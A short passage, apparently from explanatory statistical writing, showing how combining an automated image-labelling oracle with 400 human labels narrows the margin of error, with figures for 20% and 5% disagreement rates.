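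This calculation also shows how much human labelling the oracle saves. If people and the oracle disagree on 20% of the sample, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the 4.8 points from using the 400 human labels alone. If they disagree on only 5%, with the oracle accepting 63% and people 60%, the margin falls to about 2.2 points. Reaching that precision without the oracle would take nearly 2,000 human-labelled images.
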